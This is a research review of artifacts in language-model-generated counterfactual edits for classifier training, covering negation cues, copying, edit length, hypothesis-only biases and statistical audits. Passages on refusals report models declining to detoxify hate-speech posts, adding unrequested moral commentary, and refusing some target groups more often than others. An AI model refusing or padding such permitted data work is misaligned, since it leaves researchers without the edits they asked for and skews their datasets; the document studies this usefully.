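The clearest reports of edit patterns that depend on the direction of the flip come from NLI. *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* (Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues, 2024) examined 28 edits that GPT-4 had scored especially high or low. Models inserted negations to turn an entailment into a contradiction, and made the premise and hypothesis identical by copying one over the other to turn a contradiction into an entailment. Copying produces a correct entailment, but a classifier trained on such pairs can learn to predict "entailment" whenever the sentences match, without comparing their meanings. In the full data, copies made up at most 4.27% of any model's edits. The study gives no rate for negation.

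Negation also sometimes failed to change the label. One premise described two men in costumes with top hats, sunglasses and fur coats, and the hypothesis was "People in costumes". Llama 2 70B changed the men to women and wrote "no hats, no sunglasses, no coats, no lights". The new premise still entails the hypothesis, but its intended label was "contradiction". Such an edit teaches the classifier to associate "no" with contradiction even when the premise doesn't contradict the hypothesis.

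*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models edited NLI pairs and sentences labelled by topic, such as travel or health, in six languages. In English and German, where negation takes a single word, they tended to add "not" and leave the rest of the sentence alone, which often failed to change the label. The paper again gives no rate and does not separate the results by the direction of the label flip. The models changed similar words in English, German and Spanish, so switching between European languages may do little to vary a generator's edits.

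The same study reports "copy-paste" rates of 2.1% for NLI and 6.7% for topics, but it uses the term for cases where the model returns the original text unchanged. These cases put two identical texts with different labels into the training data, which adds noise but not a cue.

There is little evidence on negation in edits of harmful language. Flan-T5 changed "women sportscasters bug me" to "women sportscasters don't bug me", which Sen and colleagues list among the hardest sexism edits to learn. In their regressions, adding a negation had no clear effect on how easily the classifier learned an edit. Polyjuice made few negation edits on hate speech, although it has a control code for negation.

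### Length and fluency

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how much several generators changed the original text. They defined distance as the number of changed words divided by the length of the original. Perplexity measures how poorly GPT-2 predicts a text, so a low value means predictable, usually fluent, wording.

| Editor | Distance, reviews | Perplexity, reviews | Distance, hate speech | Perplexity, hate speech |
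|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.14 | 48.0 | 0.31 | 229 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.16 | 49.5 | 0.16 | 236 |
| GPT-4 | 0.29 | 49.1 | 0.49 | 209 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.64 | 47.0 | no edits | no edits |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.37 | 33.9 | no edits | no edits |
| Mistral 7B | 1.06 | 48.6 | 0.69 | 365 |
| Mistral 56B | 0.57 | 35.6 | 0.56 | 402 |

The number of changes between two texts cannot exceed the length of the longer one, so Llama 2 70B's average distance of 1.37 means that many of its reviews were longer than the originals, or that a few were much longer. The study does not report length by flip direction, so this added length is at most a provenance cue. The same is true of low perplexity, which two of the larger models show on film reviews. Low perplexity does not mark all model edits, since the two Mistral models produced less predictable text than people did on hate speech.

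In Nguyen and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 changed hate-speech posts about half as much as people did, whereas in Sen's study ChatGPT, based on the same model family, changed them more than twice as much. Both studies took their posts and human edits from the same dataset, but their prompts differed. Nguyen and colleagues showed the model a similar human edit and told it to find the important words, choose replacements and substitute them. Sen's data also included some refusals, which would have increased the average edit distance. Still, the contrast suggests that edit distance depends on the prompt at least as much as on the model, and that a figure for one prompt should not be used to describe a model's general behaviour.

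Newer models can stay close to the original text. When Wang and colleagues tested iFlip, they also gave three models a plain prompt to edit film reviews. The edits by Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B had similarities to the originals of 0.90 and 0.87, but those by the smaller OLMo 2 7B reached only 0.58. Perplexities ranged from 35 to 39. Repeated attempts to flip the label can move the text further from the original. On news topics, Qwen3's edits with the plain prompt changed a classifier's prediction in only 16% of cases, at a similarity of 0.86. Repeated attempts with written feedback raised the rate to 73% but lowered the similarity to 0.54. A developer who selects edits by flip rate alone may therefore also select for heavier rewriting.

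### Refusals and missing edits

A generator can also distort the data by failing to supply edits for some originals. The next table shows the share of originals for which Sen and colleagues had a usable edit, calculated from their counts. The human figure for sexism is low partly because the dataset's creators removed invalid edits.

| Editor | Sexist to non-sexist | Hateful to not hateful | Not hateful to hateful |
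|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| Polyjuice | 56% | 50% | 59% |
| Flan-T5 | 92% | 93% | 89% |
| ChatGPT | 99.8% | 99% | 99% |

ChatGPT's near-complete coverage in both directions is misleading because it includes refusals. The researchers removed responses containing "As a language model" but missed refusals that were worded differently. These stayed in the data with the label "hate" because the researchers had requested a hateful edit. Four of the five hate-speech texts that are hardest to learn are refusals, including one that begins "I'm sorry, I cannot comply with this request".

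A stock apology like this would be a nearly perfect direction cue if it were common enough, but the classifier did not learn it here. The hardest refusal scored −4.4, a probability of about 2% for "hate". The paper does not report how many refusals ended up in the data.

Nguyen and colleagues obtained no hate-speech edits from Llama 2 because of its safety training. They also noticed that GPT-4 changed or dropped references to torture and sexual content in film reviews when asked only to reverse the sentiment. They checked just 14 reviews and did not report whether this depended on whether the sentiment was changed from positive to negative or the reverse.

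Models also sometimes refuse to make hateful text harmless. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to remove the toxicity from posts while preserving their meaning, in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detoxification*. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% for Qwen3 30B on one dataset to 32.5% for Mixtral on another. These figures include partial refusals, in which the model rewrites the post but adds moral commentary. If this commentary stays in the training data, its stock phrases become tied to the label "not hateful".

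The models refused posts about some target groups more often than others. Averaged over models and datasets, the share of refusals that were about nationality was 1.63 times the share of such posts in the data, compared with 0.81 times for gender and sex. A model that refused 10% of all posts would refuse roughly 16% of those about nationality and 8% of those about gender and sex. Each refusal leaves a hateful original without a harmless counterpart, so words for nationalities would keep more of their association with hate speech.

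The newest generators in these studies, including the three papers from January 2026, date from 2025. The studies show that added negation, unflipped labels and refusals still occurred in models released after 2023, but not whether they occur in models released in 2026.

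## Auditing the generated data before training

Before training a model, developers can compute the counts that published studies leave out, using their own generated data. The audit requires the texts, their labels and a record of which original each edit came from. It starts with simple tables, then uses small classifiers, which can find patterns that nobody thought to count.

### Counts by label and flip direction

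The first table should list text length, negation rate and the most frequent phrases for each label, separately for originals and edits. With two labels, this also separates the flip directions, because every edit labelled negative was originally positive. But NLI has three labels, and an edit labelled contradiction may have started as either entailment or neutral. That gives six flip directions, and each needs its own row.

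The next table shows how many texts contain a negation word in an invented sentiment dataset with 500 originals per label and one edited version of each.

| Texts | Number | With negation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals, positive | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Originals, negative | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Edits, negative to positive | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| Edits, positive to negative | 500 | 300 | 60% |

The edits in the last row came from texts with a negation rate of 10%, so the generator raised the rate by 50 percentage points. Some increase is legitimate, since people ordinarily use negation to express a bad opinion. But genuine negative reviews have a rate of only 20%, so edits written the way reviewers write would have a rate close to that.

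The average change in length within each pair is more informative than the group averages, because reviews usually differ more in length from one another than an edit does from its original. Length is a provenance cue if edits add, say, eight words in both directions, and a direction cue if they lengthen the text in one direction and shorten it in the other.

*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara et al., 2026) lists six surface features that an audit can use for English text: the number of negation words, whether the text opens with one, the share of hedging words, the number of words, their average length, and the variety of the vocabulary. For generated edits, it makes sense to add refusals, exact copies and any wording from the prompt's examples. Tools such as UNMASK can also propose features automatically.

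Phrases need a sorting rule, because the most frequent ones are uninformative. Under a standard measure of association, the top two-word phrase for contradictions in SNLI is "in the", although only 42% of its occurrences are in contradictions. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, reduces the influence of frequency by taking its logarithm:

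score(w, l) = log count(w, l) × log [P(l | w) / P(l)].

Here count(w, l) is how often phrase w occurs with label l, P(l | w) is the share of w's occurrences that have label l, and P(l) is the share of the whole dataset that has label l. "Nobody is", which occurs only in contradictions, then ranks first, and the top 15 phrases include five negation phrases instead of one.

### Testing single features

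A count of 300 against 25 hardly needs a test. But among thousands of words, some will lean towards one label by luck, and Gardner and colleagues use a standard test of proportions to set those aside:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

In this formula, n is the number of times the feature occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the feature were unrelated to the label. If the labels are equally common, p₀ is 1/2 for two labels and 1/3 for three.

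In the invented data, 100 of the 150 originals with negation are negative (67%, z about 4). Adding the generated edits strengthens this cue, because 400 of the 475 texts with negation are then negative (84%, z about 15). If the editor had left every negation in place, the pairs would have cancelled the cue, with 150 negation texts on each side and a negative share of 50%.

The more features a developer tests, the larger z must be. For SNLI, Gardner and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction, dividing a significance level of 0.01 by the 28,000 words in the vocabulary, which gives a z threshold of about 5. Negation in the invented originals has a z of 4, which would fall below this threshold but is strong evidence for a feature chosen in advance.

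The test treats occurrences as independent draws and relies on an approximation that holds only when n is large. Gardner and colleagues count every occurrence of a word separately, which is harmless in one-sentence hypotheses. Counting texts is safer for long reviews, where one reviewer may repeat a word ten times. Counterfactual pairs also break the independence assumption, but they make the test conservative. A word left in place adds one text to each label, which increases n without adding random imbalance, so z is too small.

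Using p₀ makes a larger assumption, that no single word should predict the label at all. Gardner and colleagues defend it for tasks meant to test language understanding, and would count even "amazing" in a film review as an artifact. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this treats two kinds of word alike. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that "pizza" and "amazing" both predict a positive label. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Only the link between "pizza" and the label is worth removing, but no statistic computed from counts can distinguish the two, so someone who knows the task has to decide which links to remove.

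For counterfactual pairs, comparing the originals with the edits makes that decision easier. The examples in the table are those of the earlier sections.

| In originals | In edited texts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Leans negative | Leans negative about as much | A sentiment word, such as "dull" |
| Leans negative | Leans positive | An old spurious cue that the editor left in place, such as "horror" |
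| Rare, or no lean | Leans negative | A possible direction cue, such as "simply" |
| Rare | Common with both labels | A possible provenance cue, such as "overall" |

Negation in the invented data does not fit neatly into any row. It leans negative in both groups, but more strongly in the edits (92%) than in the originals (67%), so the developer would have to read a sample of the edits. A provenance cue such as "overall" has a z near zero when the test uses the labels. The developer can find it by running the same formula with "edited" in place of the label and the share of edits in the dataset as p₀.

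A high z means that a lean is unlikely to be due to chance, but the lean may still be slight. The counts that Román Jaimes reports give "in the" a z of about 33 for contradictions in SNLI and "no one" a z of about 34, although the contradiction shares are 42% and 93%. Gardner and colleagues found some evidence against ignoring frequent words with a slight lean. They gave single words, with no other text, to a classifier trained on SNLI and compared the 50 words with the highest z for each label with the 50 lowest. The high-z words, which include "for" and "to", raised the predicted probability of their label by 8 to 15 percentage points on average. One-word inputs are very unnatural, though, and the words may have less effect inside a sentence.

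### Classifiers that see too little

A list of words and phrases can find only the cues its maker included. A classifier can search more widely if it is given input that shouldn't reveal the label. The best-known example is the hypothesis-only classifier described earlier. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018), this classifier got about 67% of labels right on SNLI and 53% on MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in both datasets.

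Two papers repeat the test on hypotheses written by language models. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B a slightly modified version of the instructions given to SNLI's crowd workers. For each premise, a model wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Each model produced 133,629 training pairs and 6,525 test pairs. The models wrote these hypotheses from scratch rather than editing existing ones, so the results show which patterns appear when generators choose the wording freely, but they don't provide an estimate for counterfactual pairs.

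The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of BERT classifiers that saw only the hypothesis. Guessing would give about 33%.

| Trained on | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama 2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

On their own test data, the classifiers for the three models scored 86% to 96%, compared with 72% for the human-written hypotheses in SNLI. Word order hardly matters for this, since Naive Bayes, which only counts words, reached 80% to 92% on the models' hypotheses and 64% on SNLI. With just ten words as features, it still exceeded 60% for every model, but on SNLI it barely beat always choosing the most common label.

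Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, 92.7% of SNLI's, 89.7% of Llama 2's and 83.7% of Mistral's. They dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, after agreeing with fewer than 80% of its labels. GPT-4's data had the most reliable labels but also the strongest give-away cues, so a developer who checked only labels would have chosen it.

A test set written by a different model may still contain the cues found in the training data. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses scored between 68% and 81% on another's. A classifier trained on the human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's and 72% on new human ones, possibly because GPT-4's hypotheses show the crowd workers' habits more strongly.

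*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), the fuller version of the study, lists the give-away words, which have the same label in at least 80% of their occurrences. Entailments use general terms. "Outdoors" is labeled entailment 97% of the time in GPT-4's data, and "There" 99% of the time in Mistral's. Neutral hypotheses add unstated relationships or intentions, with words such as "friends" and "practicing". Contradictions contain negation, such as Mistral's "not" (94%), or an activity incompatible with the one in the premise. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of its total, and Mistral repeated "sitting on a bench" about as often.

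Several of these words appeared in the prompt. "Someone" and "catch", which give away Llama 2's neutral hypotheses, come from the prompt's example of a neutral hypothesis. "The", "sitting" and "couch", which mark Mistral's contradictions, also appear in the prompt. Both papers used a single prompt, so a different one might have produced different give-away words. The models also received each premise separately, so they could not follow the advice given to crowd workers to avoid reusing a sentence. Most pipelines for counterfactual edits also process one text at a time.

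For edited pairs, the classifier has to see the part that the generator rewrote. Román Jaimes had GPT-5 mini change the premise and keep the hypothesis, which gives every hypothesis two different labels. A hypothesis-only classifier gives the same answer for both versions, so it can't score above 50% on such pairs, whatever GPT-5 mini did to the premises. In two of the four edits printed in the paper, the model created a contradiction by adding a single word ("inside" or "alone"). If it did this often, only a premise-only classifier would show it.

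Sentiment data have no second sentence to hide, so the developer can instead train a classifier on surface features alone, as Namjoo and colleagues did with six features. They used logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to audit datasets that pair a right answer with a wrong one. They measured AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the AUC was 0.715, falling to 0.592 without the negation features. On HaluEval QA, where wrong answers average 11.2 words and right ones 2.3, it was 0.973. On MedHallu it was 0.821, while length alone gave only 0.710. MedHallu resembles one-sided augmentation because a language model wrote the wrong answers and the right ones came from medical papers.

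Two details of Namjoo and colleagues' procedure also apply to counterfactual pairs. Both members of a pair must fall on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise the test data will contain a near-copy of a training text with the opposite label. Anything the classifier has memorised about that film then favours the wrong label, which lowers its accuracy and can make contaminated data look clean. To judge significance, they swapped the labels within randomly chosen pairs, up to 10,000 times, and counted how often the shuffled data scored as high as the real data. Unlike the z-statistic, this test accounts for the pairing.

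If the originals already contain cues, a more useful baseline than chance is the score of the same classifier trained and tested on an equal number of originals. Kaushik's team found that augmentation with human-edited NLI pairs lowered the hypothesis-only score. If generated edits raise it, they have added more cues that give away the label than they removed.

### Telling edits from originals within a label

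The remaining classifier predicts whether a text is original or edited. This matters even when the labels are balanced, because a model trained on the data can learn to recognise edits, apply an old shortcut to the originals and reverse it for the edits. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) sets out the general procedure. The developer marks each text as original or edited, shuffles the texts, trains a classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the two groups were alike, accuracy would stay near 50%.

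It is better to train separate detectors on the texts labelled positive and those labelled negative. In the invented data, a detector that used only negation would correctly classify 70% of the negative texts as edits or originals (300 edits with negation and 400 originals without it, out of 1,000). On the positive texts, where the edits contain less negation than the originals, it could reach only 52.5%. A single detector for all 2,000 texts would score about 59% and hide the difference between the two labels.

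However, a detector can score well above 50% at telling edits from originals even if the generator left no artifacts. Among the positive texts, the originals come from satisfied reviewers, while the edits began as complaints and keep any wording the generator didn't change. "Horror" will be more common in these edits than in the originals, and the detector can use that difference. If an old shortcut like this agrees with the label in 90% of originals, the detector can use it to reach 90% accuracy even when the edits are flawless.

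The developer can estimate this baseline by keeping only the words that each original shares with its edit and training a classifier to predict the original's label from them. The baseline may be low for film reviews, since the classifiers that Kaushik's team trained on the unedited text alone scored little above chance. A detector that scores in the high fifties (percent) would therefore not be a concern.

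Another check is to train the detector on the negative texts and apply it to the positive ones. A provenance cue such as "overall" marks edits in both groups, so it keeps accuracy above 50%. "Horror" marks originals among the negative texts but edits among the positive ones, so it pulls accuracy below 50%. The negation detector from the invented data would fall to 47.5%. If detectors trained on each label do well on that label but neither transfers to the other, the likely causes are old shortcuts or artifacts specific to one direction, and the words they weight most heavily should show which.

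Small datasets limit what the detector can establish. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that texts used to train the detector cannot also be used to measure its accuracy, and that such tests have little power. With 200 held-out texts, guessing gives an accuracy between 43% and 57% in 95 cases out of 100. *Synthesis parameter effect detection using quantitative representations and high dimensional distribution distances* (2023) gives a formula for the number of held-out texts needed, on the strict condition that the 95% intervals around the detector's accuracy and around chance do not overlap. It gives about 92 texts for an accuracy of 70%, about 380 for 60%, and about 1,530 for 55%. With very large datasets, even an accuracy of 51% is statistically significant, so the accuracy itself matters more than the p-value.

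### What an audit cannot show

Data can pass the single-feature tests and still contain patterns that predict the label. Suppose a generator puts "overall" at the start of 200 negative edits and at the end of 200 positive ones. The word's share is 50% and its z is zero, yet its position predicts the label every time. Counting longer patterns helps detect such cases. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, searched SNLI hypotheses for patterns of up to three words, with gaps allowed. Hypotheses containing "a human" were entailments 96.4% of the time, and those containing "tall human" were neutral 99.7% of the time. A classifier that used such patterns reached 64.4% from the hypothesis alone, compared with 60.2% for single words. They ignored any pattern found in fewer than 50 texts, because a pattern that occurs only once always has a share of 100%.

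Other cues exist only in the relation between premise and hypothesis. The copied sentences described earlier are an example, since neither sentence looks unusual without the other. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) presents artificial datasets in which a trivial pattern determines the label, but no classifier that sees only part of the input can find it. The paper also looks for such patterns in SNLI. Earlier work had called SNLI examples hard if hypothesis-only classifiers failed on them, but adding simple premise patterns to such a classifier solved 15% of these examples. Surface features miss even more. In the audit by Namjoo and colleagues, SNLI's AUC was only 0.591, and they warn that a low score does not prove that a dataset is clean.

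A classifier will not necessarily use every cue found in the audit. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, edited the context in NLI examples and found that classifiers trained on the full input often got the right answer where the hypothesis alone was misleading. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and datasets and concludes that reliance on such cues varies with the task and the dataset. Proebsting and Poliak leave open how much the cues they found would harm a classifier that also reads the premise.

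There is good evidence that some classifiers use these cues. Liu and colleagues trained BERT on full SNLI pairs, and it scored 98.2% where the hypothesis patterns agreed with the label and 71.2% where they pointed to a different label, though the second group may also be harder for other reasons. Namjoo and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They had a language model write 131 new pairs of answers in which the surface cues pointed to the false answer, and trained nine classifiers both on all of TruthfulQA and on a subset with most of the surface cues removed. Five did significantly better on the new pairs when trained on the subset than when trained on the full dataset. One of them, built on Llama 3.2 3B, improved from 26.7% to 45.0%, which is still below chance. The other four showed no significant difference.

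A developer has to train a classifier to find out which kind a dataset will produce. The method in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2024) then requires only held-out data, which can contain the same cues. It compares the classifier's performance on texts where a word appears with its usual label and on texts where it does not, and uses a permutation test to check whether the gap is larger than expected by chance.

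## Evidence from classifiers trained on edited pairs

Most experiments with classifiers trained on counterfactual pairs used human edits. A classifier trained on edited pairs can do badly for reasons unrelated to spurious cues. Some edits may have the wrong label, or the edits may cover only a few of the ways a label can change. An edited text also repeats most of its original, so a thousand edits contain less new material than a thousand new texts.

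### Unfamiliar kinds of edit

Joshi and He used linguistic rules to sort the human edits of SNLI and BoolQ into six types. The counts include both the originals and their edits.

| Edit type | What the editor changed | Texts, NLI | Texts, BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A negation word | 200 | 683 |
| Quantifier | A number or quantity, such as "many" to "three" | 344 | 414 |
| Lexical | A few words, keeping the part of speech, such as "swimming" to "running" | 1,568 | 1,737 |
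| Insert | Nothing except added words or short phrases | 1,462 | 536 |
| Delete | Nothing except removed words | 562 | 44 |
| Resemantic | A short phrase, keeping the rest of the sentence structure | 2,760 | 1,866 |

They then trained RoBERTa on one type of edit at a time and tested it on all the types. Each NLI training set contained 700 originals and their 700 edits, and the baseline was trained on 1,400 unedited SNLI pairs, so all the training sets were the same size. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs, in percent.

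| Type of edit in the NLI test set | Trained on unedited pairs | Trained on lexical edits | Trained on insertions | Trained on resemantic edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 75.2 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 77.1 |
| Insert | 74.9 | 68.6 | 79.3 | 76.4 |
| Resemantic | 76.8 | 71.5 | 70.5 | 75.3 |
| Quantifier | 74.4 | 69.9 | 66.3 | 71.3 |
| Negation | 69.3 | 66.0 | 55.0 | 66.8 |
| Delete | 65.8 | 61.8 | 69.8 | 70.2 |

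Training on lexical edits or insertions improved accuracy on edits of the same type by more than four points, but usually lowered it on other types. The largest drop was 14 points, when a classifier trained on insertions was tested on negation edits. Training on resemantic edits, which replace a phrase, caused smaller losses, probably because the category is broad enough to overlap with other types. However, it did not improve accuracy over the baseline, even on resemantic edits.

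Joshi and He attribute these losses to incomplete edits, the problem behind their Proposition 1, which lead the classifier to neglect whatever the editors left unchanged. An editing cue could produce some of the same results. If workers often made a hypothesis neutral by adding a detail, a classifier could learn that longer hypotheses are less likely to be entailed. It would then do well on insertions and also on deletions, which shorten the hypothesis. The classifier trained on insertions beat the baseline on deletions by four points. But a classifier that had properly learned how added detail affects entailment would show the same pattern, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

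For BoolQ, training only on edited pairs gave results no better than guessing. Joshi and He therefore kept the training set at its full size of 9,427 questions and replaced some of them so that 683 were edits of a single type.

| Type of edit in the BoolQ test set | Trained on unedited questions | With lexical edits | With negation edits | With resemantic edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 65.8 | 77.4 | 63.2 | 72.3 |
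| Negation | 62.6 | 64.3 | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Resemantic | 69.0 | 80.8 | 66.7 | 75.6 |
| Quantifier | 61.0 | 70.8 | 61.8 | 70.0 |
| Insert | 57.1 | 66.8 | 65.4 | 64.9 |

A narrow set of edits did much less visible harm here. Lexical and resemantic edits helped on every type, and negation edits lowered scores by only two to three points on two of them. The large share of ordinary questions may have protected the classifier, since it was still trained on evidence that the edits left unchanged.

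### Variety, data size and pretraining

Real collections of edits mix the types, so Joshi and He also trained classifiers on mixtures and tested them out-of-distribution on MultiNLI. They began with insertions and added one type at a time, keeping the training set at 1,400 texts. Accuracy rose with the number of types. The amount of data cannot explain this increase, but starting with insertions might have exaggerated it. Training on insertions had given the worst results on most other types, so replacing some insertions with almost any other type could have helped.

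Adding more edited data of the same kind helped less. Training on edited NLI data gave better results than training on an equal amount of unedited data only below about 2,000 texts, and worse results above that. For BoolQ, with MultiRC, another reading-comprehension dataset, as the out-of-distribution test, edited and unedited data worked about equally well at 1,000 texts, and adding more edited questions made the results worse. Joshi and He suspect that the classifier overfitted to the few edit types in the data.

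The choice of pretrained model mattered too. BERT scored 60.2% on MultiNLI after training on the edited pairs and 59.7% after training on unedited ones, a difference well within the variation between runs. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 70.0% with the edits and 73.8% without them. A stronger model may already learn most of what it could get from the edits by training on ordinary SNLI pairs.

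Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, had earlier tested the whole collection of human NLI edits. They trained RoBERTa on 1,700 original SNLI pairs, on the same pairs plus their edits (8,300 in all), and on 8,300 unedited SNLI pairs. Its median accuracy on MultiNLI was higher with the edits than with the 1,700 originals alone, but no higher than with the larger unedited set.

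Repetition plausibly explains the absence of a gain on MultiNLI. The edited collection contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the unedited set of the same size and 21,500 in the originals alone. By this measure, a human edit adds less variety than a new example, so the absence of a gain is not evidence of a harmful cue.

### Negation in human edits

Huang and colleagues also used a negation stress test, which gives better evidence. It appends "and false is not true" to the hypotheses of MultiNLI pairs. The phrase doesn't change the correct label, but its "not" misleads a classifier that treats negation as a sign of contradiction. RoBERTa did worse on this test when its training data included the edits than when it was trained on either of the other sets.

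One classifier was trained on the 1,700 originals alone, and the other on those originals plus 6,600 edits. The classifier trained with the edits was more accurate on MultiNLI as a whole but did worse on the negation test. A shortage of training data cannot explain the worse result, since this classifier had more data. Huang and colleagues speculated that the edits had strengthened a link between negation and contradiction that the originals already contained.

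Joshi and He found that contradiction was already the most common label among the original hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't", and that the edits increased its share. They then tested classifiers on two sets of counter-examples: the same stress test, and natural MultiNLI pairs in which the hypothesis contains a negation but does not contradict the premise. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

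| Training data, equal in size | Stress test | Natural counter-examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited SNLI pairs | 57.5 (4.6) | 63.3 (3.8) |
| Pairs with human edits | 49.6 (1.5) | 55.7 (4.2) |

The falls of 7.9 and 7.6 points are both at least three times their standard error over five runs, so they are unlikely to be due to luck in training. But RoBERTa trained on the edits also lost 3.8 points on MultiNLI as a whole. If this general weakness lowers accuracy on the counter-examples by about as much, it accounts for roughly half of each fall, and the remaining four points are less than twice their standard error. On its own, this table is therefore weaker evidence for a negation cue than the size of the falls suggests. It is more convincing alongside the result of Huang and colleagues, where accuracy on the negation test fell while general accuracy rose.

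Having too few types of edit would produce this failure less directly. A classifier that neglects some of the evidence has no particular reason to be misled by an irrelevant "not" unless it also gives negation too much weight. That can happen when editors use negation far more for one label than for the others. In that case, the lack of variety would be the source of the spurious cue rather than a competing explanation.

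Wrong labels may have contributed to the cue. Kaushik's team had other workers check the NLI edits, but *DISCO* (2022), which describes a way of editing NLI pairs with GPT-3, gives those human edits an average flip-rate score of only 82.6%. The score was about 86% for edits meant to produce contradictions. Edits that added "not" without producing a real contradiction would strengthen the cue, but they are unlikely to account for all of it, because most of the edits are correct.

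Joshi and He found that the edits also strengthened the association between word overlap and entailment. The label is usually entailment when more than 90% of the words in a hypothesis also occur in the premise. The effect on classifiers is unknown because they scored below 10% on the non-entailments in HANS, a dataset built to test for this shortcut, whether or not their training data included the edits. Scores that low could hardly fall further.

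Human edits can also reduce reliance on spurious features. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) compared the top-ranked features of classifiers trained with and without these edits. Without them, the top 20 included words such as "script" for sentiment and "football" for sexism. With them, the top features were more often emotion words for sentiment, gendered words for sexism and slurs for hate speech. The improvement was clear for sentiment and smaller for the other two tasks.

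The paper counts gendered words as core features of sexism. But when editors make sexist posts harmless by deleting those words, a high weight on them could equally reflect the editing. Ranking the features cannot settle which explanation is right, because that depends on someone's judgement of which words belong to the task.

### Classifiers trained on generated edits

There is even less evidence about generated edits. A limited search of papers up to October 2026 found no study that trained a classifier on generated counterfactual pairs and then either retested it with the editing cue removed or checked whether it had learned to recognise edits. Published evaluations mostly compare accuracy with and without the generated data, which cannot separate the effect of a cue from that of other possible faults in the edits.

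*Macro* (2026), which trains a generator to write better multilingual edits, includes one such comparison. Edits from a model without this training lowered a classifier's accuracy by 0.8% on one dataset and 2.2% on another, while edits from the trained generator raised it on both. *Macro* attributes the difference to edit quality. The training data included only edits to which a model assigned the intended label, which should have removed some wrong labels. But an edit can pass this filter by triggering a shortcut, as with iFlip's checking classifier.

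Wrong labels are a more likely explanation in Wang and colleagues' multilingual study, where augmentation gave mixed results for both accuracy and robustness. In English, the generated edits changed a classifier's prediction in 87% to 92% of cases on the topic task but in only 43% to 51% on NLI. Some unchanged predictions may be the classifier's own mistakes, but the NLI figures are low enough that many of those edits probably did not match their labels. Wang and colleagues also say that imperfect edits limited the gains.

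*Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) found that a classifier improved more when trained on edits that had passed the paper's checks than on edits from a plain prompt. The classifier judges the opinion about one aspect of a product or service, such as the food in a restaurant. It scored 62.8% on counterfactual test pairs after training on originals, 68.7% after adding edits from a plain prompt, and 74.6% after adding the checked edits. The checked edits also raised accuracy on ordinary test data from 87.2% to 88.4%. The larger gain on counterfactual pairs is harder to interpret, because it could partly reflect patterns shared by the training and test edits if the same generator produced both.

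The same generator can help on one dataset and harm on another. Li and colleagues added generated edits to tiny training sets, called 5-shot and 10-shot after the number of examples. With edits by the chat version of Llama 2 7B, 5-shot accuracy rose from 59.7% to 81.9% on SST-2, a collection of short sentences from film reviews, but fell from 57.1% to 52.9% on full-length IMDb reviews. The base version, which was not trained to follow instructions, lowered accuracy on both datasets, so extra text alone did not produce the gain on SST-2. The losses could come from edits that failed to reverse the sentiment, since a long review has many places where the old opinion can remain, or from a spurious cue in the edits.

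Using a language model does not always cause these problems. In *DISCO*'s comparison, GPT-3's edits had an average flip-rate score of 83.1%, about the same as the human edits. They were also more varied, scoring 0.23 on Self-BLEU, a measure of overlapping wording, while the human edits scored 0.79. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that looser rewrites, which change more than a few words, gave better out-of-distribution results in sentiment classification than minimal edits. This supports the view that training on too few types of edit limits classifiers. The looser rewrites still needed to stay fairly close to the originals, and a freer rewrite gives a generator more room to introduce its own patterns.

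Sen and colleagues found that ChatGPT's edits helped less than human edits on hate speech. This result has the same ambiguity, because so many of ChatGPT's edits left the meaning of the text unchanged.

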